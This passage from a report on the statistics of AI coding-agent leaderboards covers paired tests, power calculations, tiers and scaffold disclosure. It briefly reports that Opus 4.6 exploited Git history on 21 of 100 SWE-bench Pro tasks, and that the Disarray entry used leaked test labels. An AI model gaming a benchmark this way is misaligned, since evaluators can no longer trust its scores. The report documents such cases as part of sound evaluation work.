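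The interval for the difference is narrower because both agents attempted the same tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall, but the gap between them changes much less. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of language models on the same questions. A paired comparison typically needed fewer than half as many questions as one that treated the two scores as unrelated.

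For agents that pass or fail each task once, the standard paired method is *McNemar's test*. It uses only the *discordant* tasks, which one agent solved and the other did not. The top two entries on SWE-bench Verified in July 2026 both resolved 396 tasks:

| | Second agent passes | Second agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| First agent passes | 378 | 18 |
| First agent fails | 18 | 86 |

The 378 tasks that both agents passed and the 86 that both failed don't help to decide which agent is better. Each agent passed 18 of the other 36, so those tasks give no reason to prefer either.

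If two agents are equally good, each discordant task is like a coin toss. The test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, called the p-value. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if this chance is below 5%. With 61 discordant tasks:

- A split of 31 to 30 is as even as possible and shows nothing.
- A split of 38 to 23 has a p-value of about 0.07, so it narrowly misses the 5% level.
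- A split of 39 to 22 has a p-value of about 0.04 and is significant.

The smallest significant gap is therefore 17 of the 500 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points. If the two agents had run on different sets of 500 tasks and each scored around 79%, the gap would have to be about 5 points to be significant.

McNemar's test requires task-by-task results, which many announcements leave out. Without them, the standard error of the difference can be approximated. Wang found that on many benchmarks, it is about equal to the standard error of one score when both models are run on the same tasks. At 79% on 500 tasks, that is 1.8 points, so a gap has to reach about 3.6 points, or two standard errors, to be statistically significant.

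When agents have several trials per task, the evaluator can compare their average results on each task instead. Vrdoljak and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of these per-task differences 20,000 times and counted how often the average gap was as large as the real one. For Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the p-value was 0.20, so their 3.6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### The rank audit of SWE-bench Verified

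Liu and colleagues, who also found the wide scaffold ranges on this leaderboard, used paired tests to check whether its ranking was meaningful. They worked from the published result of every submission on every task as of 30 July 2026.

The top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51. Only the remaining 164 could distinguish any of the ten, so the benchmark's effective size for this comparison is 164 tasks instead of 500. This size depends on which agents are compared. For all 134 submissions, it is 94% of the tasks, because weak agents fail many that the leaders pass.

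The leaders also succeed on mostly the same tasks. In pairs of agents that each solved at least 370 tasks, the stronger agent typically solved 93.5% of the tasks the weaker one solved. If their successes were unrelated, the figure would be about 77%. Faulty tasks don't seem to be the main reason for the shared results. Human reviewers had estimated that 49% of the 285 shared successes would take less than 15 minutes, compared with 14% of the 51 shared failures.

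Liu and colleagues then applied McNemar's test to each pair of adjacent agents in the top thirty. None of the 29 differences was significant at the 5% level. In the median pair, 61 tasks were solved by only one of the two agents, and the scores differed by one task, as in a split of 31 to 30. Differences between agents up to five places apart weren't significant either.

On the Test split, which contains all 2,294 original SWE-bench tasks, the same method separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. Having more tasks helped, but so did the wider range of ability. Scores ran from 0.2% to 52.6%, and neighbours typically differed by 42 tasks. On Verified, the top thirty all scored within 8.8 points of one another, so the gaps between neighbours had to be small.

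Removing the tasks that all the leading agents pass or all fail spreads out the scores but doesn't make neighbours in the ranking statistically separable. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks that some of the top twenty agents passed and others failed, the range of scores in the top thirty widened from 8.8 to 18.7 points. There were still no separable neighbours, because McNemar's test already ignored tasks on which the two agents being compared had the same result.

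The leaderboard has only one run per submission, so the audit can't show which disagreements would persist in a rerun. When Liu and Han reran unchanged agents, the outcome changed on 13% of their hard tasks, which is close to the 12% of Verified that 61 discordant tasks represent. Reruns would probably change a smaller share of outcomes on the full benchmark, which has many easy tasks, but much of the disagreement between neighbours may still be due to chance.

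### Tiers and multiple tests

A leaderboard can group agents into tiers instead of giving each a separate rank. Liu and colleagues started with the top agent and moved down the list, adding agents to its tier until they reached one whose results differed significantly from the leader's under McNemar's test. That agent then led the next tier. The top thirty agents fell into three tiers of 8, 12 and 10, and scores in the first tier ranged from 76.4% to 79.2%.

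The tiers depend on how strict the test is. Thirty agents form 435 pairs, and if all the agents were equally good, a 5% test would still separate up to about 22 pairs by chance. *Holm's correction* allows for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by 435, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by 434, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The correction reduced the number of pairs that could be separated from 194 to 41, and the three tiers became two, of 19 and 11 agents.

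Holm's method limits the risk of wrongly declaring even one pair of models different, so it misses some real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the differences it reports. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers both. It corrects for every pair tested, because an evaluator who runs 435 tests and reports only the best five has had 435 chances of a lucky result.

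Tiers have sharp boundaries that the data may not support. Suppose agents A, B and C resolve 396, 386 and 376 tasks, and each pair has 60 tasks that only one of the two resolves. The difference between A and C is statistically significant (40 of those tasks to 20, p ≈ 0.01), but the differences between A and B and between B and C are not. The rule puts B in A's tier, although B is just as close to C.

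Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, give each agent a range of possible ranks. If an agent is significantly worse than two of nine others and significantly better than five, it ranks between third and fifth. They build the ranges from paired tests with Holm's correction. In their simulations with tied models, these ranges contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for ranges based on resampling the data.

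### Why failing to separate two agents doesn't prove them equal

A result that isn't significant may only mean that the benchmark is too small. Suppose that, out of 500 tasks, one agent solves 31 that the other fails, and the other solves 30 that the first fails. The measured gap is 0.2 points, but the 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −2.9 to +3.3 points, so either agent could be almost 3 points better. To show that two agents are practically equal, an evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If the limit is 2 points, the whole interval has to lie between −2 and +2, so this result doesn't show that the agents are practically equal.

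Agents with similar average scores can also differ in ways that matter to users. On the 100 tasks by Vrdoljak and colleagues, the average scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could not be distinguished, but their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks. Opus earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. Astra was more consistent, earning full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus.

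### How many tasks a gap requires

A test that can only just find a gap significant will often miss it. If one agent is truly 3.4 points better and the threshold is 3.4 points, luck will put the measured gap below the threshold about half the time. Evaluators therefore usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which is called 80% *power*. For two agents that attempt the same tasks once, Kotawala's formula can be written as

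n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

where g is the true gap and d is the share of tasks on which the agents disagree, both as fractions. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% significance level with 80% power. The table applies the formula to two rates of disagreement, 12.2% (61 of 500 tasks) and 25%. The last column gives the number of tasks per agent if two agents with pass rates around 75% run on different tasks.

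| True gap | Same tasks, 12.2% disagreement | Same tasks, 25% disagreement | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 | 190 | 290 |
| 5 points | 380 | 780 | 1,200 |
| 2 points | 2,400 | 4,900 | 7,400 |
| 1 point | 9,600 | 20,000 | 29,000 |

Halving the smallest score gap that a benchmark can reliably detect requires about four times as many tasks. If two agents get different results on 12.2% of tasks, the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified can reliably detect a gap of about 4.3 points. If they differ on 25% of tasks, the smallest detectable gap is about 6 points with all 500 tasks and about 18 points with a 50-task subset. These figures account only for chance, and differences in memory or time limits can add to the error.

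Liu and colleagues estimate that the gap between a typical pair of top entries on Verified would become statistically significant with about 26,000 tasks, assuming the same pattern of disagreement continued. Such a pair disagrees on 54 tasks, with one agent solving 28 of them and the other solving the remaining 26. If the split were about 32 to 22, some 900 tasks would be enough. Adding tasks on which the leaders differ in ability would therefore help much more than adding the usual mix. If two agents are equally good, adding tasks will not reliably separate them.

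### How many trials a gap requires

Running each task K times reduces the part of the error that comes from reruns. Miller's formula for the number of tasks becomes

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / g²

where ω² measures how much the true gap between the agents varies from task to task, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each agent's result varies when it repeats a task. In Miller's example with 198 tasks, going from one trial per task to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited trials would reduce it only to 6.6, because ω² stays the same.

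Extra runs help most when the agents are nearly alike. Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified. The error from rerunning the models was about six times the error from the choice of tasks, since the same tasks were hard for both. Averaging results over five consecutive training checkpoints turned a doubtful difference (1.7 standard errors) into a clear one (3.5). A developer who has changed one prompt in a scaffold is probably in a similar position. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, however, have such different strengths that, after five runs, most of the uncertainty about the gap between their scores comes from the choice of tasks, and more runs would hardly reduce that uncertainty.

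An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of error is larger can find out with a small trial. Zhou and colleagues recommend running each task two or three times, which is enough to estimate both errors roughly, and then spending most of the remaining budget on new tasks.

If only the existing tasks matter, repeated runs can eventually detect any real gap. For agents whose scores vary by 1.5 points from run to run, the median in their experiment, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many full runs of Verified each agent needs for 80% power:

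| True gap on these 500 tasks | Runs per agent | Trials for two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 2,000 |
| 2 points | 9 | 9,000 |
| 1 point | 36 | 36,000 |

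## Which comparisons between setups hold

Running more trials reduces the effect of chance, but two scores can also differ because testers ran the benchmark differently. Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro is a useful example because at least five organisations have published scores for it.

### One model on one benchmark

Scale AI made the benchmark, and Deng and colleagues list the model at 45.9% on its leaderboard. Anthropic reports about 52% in the model's system card. The Qwen team tested it as a rival to its own model in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested it for a public dashboard. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) gives results for three commercial scaffolds. Augment Code, which sells one of them, ran all three.

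| Who ran it | Scaffold | Score | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | SWE-agent | 45.9% | No cost limit, 250 turns |
| Qwen team | SWE-agent | 51.6% | 300 turns, later Git history removed |
| Qwen team | mini-SWE-agent | 50.2% | The same |
| CAIS | Terminus-2 | 51.4% | 100 minutes, 8 processors, 16 GB of memory, Git history hidden, GitHub blocked |
| Anthropic | Not stated | 51.6% with extended thinking, 52.0% without | Average of five runs |
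| Augment Code | Auggie | 51.8% | Limits not stated |
| Augment Code | Cursor | 50.2% | The same |
| Augment Code | Claude Code | 49.8% | The same |

Two scores near 50% on the same 731 tasks have to differ by about 3.7 points for the difference to be statistically significant. All the scores except Scale's lie within 2.3 points of one another, so chance could explain the differences among them. Scale's score is 3.9 to 6.1 points lower than the rest.

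Scale and the Qwen team both used SWE-agent, so the choice of scaffold is unlikely to explain why Scale's score is lower than the Qwen team's 51.6%. The Qwen team also got a higher score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent, 50.5% compared with Scale's 43.6%, so the cause is probably something in the setup that affects both models.

The Qwen team allowed 50 more turns, which may have helped. The grader also changed in early 2026, when Deng and colleagues fixed the scripts for some tasks that took too long to grade, then removed outdated tests, including some that required the year to be 2025. These changes can't fully explain the higher scores, because Anthropic published its higher score before either one. Agents looking up published fixes is also an unlikely explanation, since the Qwen team and CAIS both took steps to prevent it and still got higher scores than Scale.

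The gap for DeepSeek-V3.2 is much larger. It scores 15.6% on Scale's board and 46.0% in the Qwen team's test, both with SWE-agent. Scale ran some models with a spending cap and only 50 turns, which may explain the lower score. The model, benchmark and scaffold name alone are not enough to explain the difference.

Joobandi credits Auggie's lead over Cursor and Claude Code to its search index, which finds relevant code by meaning as well as by keyword. The post says that Auggie solved 15 more tasks than Cursor and 17 more than Claude Code, although the printed percentages imply about 12 and 15. By either count, the lead is small enough that it could be due to chance.

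Two other scores for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code have circulated. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 55.4%, citing a page by Morph, a company that sells coding tools. Quesma (2026) printed the same number in a chart, marked as self-reported. By November 2026, Morph's leaderboard page no longer listed that score for Opus 4.5. Morph's *Augment Code vs Claude Code in 2026* gives about 34.8% for what appears to be Augment's test, although Augment's post gives 49.75%. It is worth tracing second-hand scores like these to whoever ran the test before drawing conclusions from them.

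### Four ways to compare agents

Running every model in one scaffold shows which model does best in that scaffold. SWE-bench's Bash Only view uses mini-SWE-agent for this, and according to the SWE-bench website, the maintainers don't tune the setup to raise scores. CAIS uses Terminus-2 and keeps the machine, the time limit and the agent's access to published fixes the same for every model.

The weakness of this design is that the scaffold may suit some models better than others. When CAIS ran three versions of GPT-5.4 in both Terminus-2 and Codex, they scored 4 to 15 points higher in Codex. Claude Opus 4.6, however, scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, above Anthropic's published 53.4%. Opus 4.6 therefore leads the full-size GPT-5.4 by 6 points in Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4 in the companies' published scores.

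A leaderboard can also stop using the same scaffold for every model. Scale now runs newer models in mini-SWE-agent, so its scores of 51.9% for Opus 4.6 and 45.9% for Opus 4.5 come from different scaffolds. CAIS ran both models in the same scaffold and found a similar gap (56.7% and 51.4%), which suggests that Opus 4.6 is better. But in Anthropic's figures, the gap is less than 2 points.

Running each model in its maker's scaffold compares products, which is what someone choosing between Codex and Claude Code needs. The leaderboard for *SWE Atlas*'s question-answering tasks lists some models both in their maker's scaffold and in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4 scores 40.8% in Codex and 36.3% in mini-SWE-agent, while Opus 4.6 scores 33.3% in Claude Code and 30.0% in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4 scores higher in both comparisons, but the leaderboard gives the two products the same rank because the difference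 between them could be due to chance.

A product comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model, and it may not show the model at its best. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, the Qwen team measured Sonnet 4.5 at 41.6% in Claude Code and 51.7% in Terminus-2.

The best result anyone has obtained with a model is an estimate of what it can do with a good scaffold, which matters for safety decisions. According to Future AGI's *Coding Agent Harness Benchmarks*, OpenAI's guide for outside evaluators distinguishes such estimates from controlled comparisons, in which the tasks, scoring and budget stay the same. Quesma's chart of the best SWE-bench Pro results in April 2026 mixes models and agents. The agent Blitzy leads with 66.5%, followed by an agent built on GPT-5.3-Codex with 59.1%. Quesma checked Blitzy's score, but the rest are self-reported.

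The best result so far is only a lower bound on what is possible, since someone may build a better scaffold. Comparing best results also favours models that many teams have worked on. The highest score in a large collection is also more likely to include some luck or cheating. Morph's page cites a March 2026 bug report in which Opus 4.6, running in mini-SWE-agent, exploited the Git history on 21 of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks.

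A full grid runs every model in every scaffold, so a reader can see the effect of each and whether some pairings are unusually good or bad. The Qwen team's grid for SWE-bench Pro has seven models and two scaffolds:

| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 50.2% | −1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.5% | 43.0% | −7.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 47.3% | 42.8% | −4.5 |
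| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.0% | 32.4% | −13.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 45.1% | 39.4% | −5.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 42.7% | 38.7% | −4.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 40.8% | 39.1% | −1.7 |

The top three models are the same in both scaffolds, but DeepSeek-V3.2 falls from fourth place to last. Testing only with mini-SWE-agent would have put DeepSeek 18 points behind Opus 4.5 instead of 6. Scale had earlier reported comparable results for Sonnet 4.5 in the two scaffolds, but here its scores are 7.5 points apart.

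The main drawback of a grid is the number of runs it requires. This one took at least 14 full runs, or about 10,000 trials, compared with seven runs for a single scaffold. Its conclusions also apply only to the scaffolds it includes.

### The case for disclosing the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the evaluator discloses the scaffold. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the model or the scaffold produced an improvement. They accept comparisons that use either a single disclosed scaffold or a grid of at least two models and two meaningfully different scaffolds.

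One study ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved scaffold shortened the history and retried failed tool calls. The full scaffold also checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
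| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. But the researchers had chosen models with similar scores and designed the scaffolds to differ, which makes a high ratio more likely. They don't claim that this ratio holds generally.

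They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons. Some of these reversals depend on a difference of one trial out of 200. GLM-5.1 beat Kimi K2.6 by that margin in the minimal scaffold, and Kimi beat GPT-5.4 by the same margin in the improved scaffold.

Their main example from SWE-bench Pro is even weaker. They attribute the whole 9.5-point difference between Scale's 45.9% for Opus 4.5 and a score of 55.4% in Claude Code to the scaffold, but the 55.4% can't be traced to a source. Augment's run of Claude Code scored only 3.9 points above Scale's result, and 1.9 points below the Qwen team's result in SWE-agent.

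One objection is that a common scaffold would solve the problem without long disclosures. Zhang and colleagues accept this design but point out that any common scaffold suits some models better than others, and DeepSeek's results in the Qwen grid support this. A common scaffold also doesn't measure how much a model could gain from a better scaffold.

Another objection is that users buy the model and scaffold together, so separating them is artificial. Zhang and colleagues agree when the goal is to choose a product. But many readers take a leaderboard as a ranking of models, and they need to know what else differed.

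Scaffolds may also matter less as models get stronger. Zhang and colleagues reply that scaffolds have become more complex as models have improved, but this doesn't show that the added complexity is necessary. With frontier models, the choice between current scaffolds makes only a small difference, which gives some support to the idea that stronger models will depend on them less.

Disclosing the scaffold matters even if scaffolds affect scores less than models do, because a scaffold's effect can be as large as the gap a reader wants to interpret, which is often only a few points. When the scaffolds are unknown, a 3-point lead for one of two capable models might disappear if both used the same scaffold, but a 30-point lead would usually remain.

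Naming the scaffold isn't enough, as the two SWE-agent scores for Opus 4.5 show. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that covers the agent's environment and limits, tools, context handling, control loop and logging, as well as how it checks its work and what it may do without permission. The card should also include the number of setups tried, because readers otherwise couldn't tell whether a developer had tried ten scaffolds and published only the best result.

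### Comparing scores over time

A chart of progress needs the same tasks, grader and conditions throughout. Models clearly improved on SWE-bench Pro, but the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% that OpenAI cited in its audit exaggerates by how much, because the two scores come from different setups. The 23.3% is GPT-5's score in the original paper, where Deng and colleagues limited each task to $2 and 50 turns. With no cost limit, 250 turns and high reasoning effort, GPT-5 scored 36.3% in their first rerun and now has 41.8% on Scale's board. Starting from 41.8%, the rise would be 38.5 points instead of 57. The 80.3% doesn't come from Scale's setup either, since the highest score on its board is 61.5%.

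Scores from the same evaluator can also stop being comparable when its setup changes. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its SWE-bench Verified scaffold in February 2026, so scores from before and after may differ even for the same model. The Bash Only view set the temperature to 0 where possible in version 1 of mini-SWE-agent and leaves it unset in version 2. The benchmark's files can change as well. According to Morph's page, the default download of SWE-bench Pro has contained the 642 repaired tasks since September 2026, so anyone reproducing an older score has to request version 1.

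When the first digit of Terminal-Bench's version number changes, agents must rerun the tasks. A new second digit means that only the grading has changed. A new third digit marks changes to documentation and similar details, so users can reuse the old scores.

Scores on versions 4.0 and 4.1 are comparable once the maintainers have regraded the older trials. Version 2.1 predates the current numbering rules. It changed instructions and resource limits, so under those rules it would have been version 3.0.

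Version 4.0 removed two tasks because they were *saturated*, meaning every model in the latest generation of every family solved them in all five attempts. It removed two more because models refused them, two because their solutions were public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

Removing saturated tasks lowers the scores of agents that passed them. Suppose an agent passes 37 of 74 tasks, or 50%. If the maintainers remove two saturated tasks that it passed, its score falls to 35 of 72, or 48.6%. If this happens with every version, the top score can stay level while agents improve. Measuring progress across versions requires running at least a few of the same agents on both versions, as Buchanan and colleagues did for 2.0 and 2.1.

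By contrast, Chan and colleagues, who maintain MLE-bench, put off all repairs until version 2. They plan to archive the current leaderboard then and add a column showing which version each result comes from.

Rerunning entries on MLE-bench would be expensive, and only the developers could rerun the 12 of 26 entries whose source code is unavailable. The delay keeps old and new scores on the same test, but it also lets new entries gain from leaked answers.

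### Reading two leaderboard rows

The table below lists what a reader needs to know about a score and applies the list to Disarray, the four-model ensemble at the top of MLE-bench, and to Opus 4.5 on Scale's SWE-bench Pro board.

| What to disclose | Disarray, 77.8% | Claude Opus 4.5, 45.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it and when | Its developers; dated 3 February 2026 | Scale AI; no date for the run |
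| Models and settings | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro Preview; no settings | Exact model version; no reasoning setting |
| Scaffold and version | Disarray; source code not available | SWE-agent; no version |
| Tasks and grader | All 75 competitions, version 1 | 731 public tasks; not clear which revision of the tests |
| Time, cost and machine | 24 hours; hardware reported only if it differs from the default | No cost limit, 250 turns; no machine |
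| Attempts | Three seeds | Not stated |
| Meaning of the ± figure | ±0.44, one standard error across seeds | ±3.60, a 95% interval based on the number of tasks |
| Access to answers | Used leaked test labels | Not stated |

Neither entry gives enough information to repeat the run, and the two ± figures can't be compared because they measure different things.

Disarray's score is for the whole system and can't be credited to any one of its four models. Measuring one model's contribution would require running the system without it, which outsiders can't do because the code isn't public. Disarray's lead over MLEvolve is too large for leaked answers to explain, but Disarray also had twice as much time per competition, 24 hours instead of 12.

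A leaderboard entry that names one model can use others too. PiEvolve and Leeroo are listed under Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but according to a footnote, some of their modules use GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

### Which pairs of scores are comparable

Scores from a subset need particular care because they are often reported under the full benchmark's name. CodeAgentBench's *SWE-Bench-Pro agent results* (2026) uses 151 tasks and ranks agents by pass@3. Its best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, scores 37.7%, while Quesma's chart lists the same model at 56.8%. Three attempts should raise a score, so the lower result may mean that the 151 tasks are harder than average or that something else in the setup differs. If a full run's task-by-task results are public, a reader can recalculate its score on the same 151 tasks, but the number of attempts and other conditions would still have to match.

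Comparing the setups in the table means assuming that they had the same time limits, machines and number of attempts, and that the difference between their results is too large to be chance.

| The two scores | What a reader can conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same task version and scaffold, different models | Which model does better in that scaffold | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 in the CAIS test |
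| Same task version and model, different scaffolds | Which scaffold works better with that model | DeepSeek-V3.2 in SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent |
| Same task version, different models and scaffolds | Which agent does better, but not whether the model or the scaffold is responsible | GPT-5.4 in Codex and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code |
| A subset and the full set | Nothing directly; recalculate the full run's score on the subset's tasks | CodeAgentBench's 151 tasks and all 731 |
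| Different versions of a benchmark | Nothing directly; rerun or regrade the older trials, depending on what changed | SWE-bench Pro with 731 and 642 tasks |
| Different benchmarks | Nothing from the size of the gap; compare the order of agents that ran on both | SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench |
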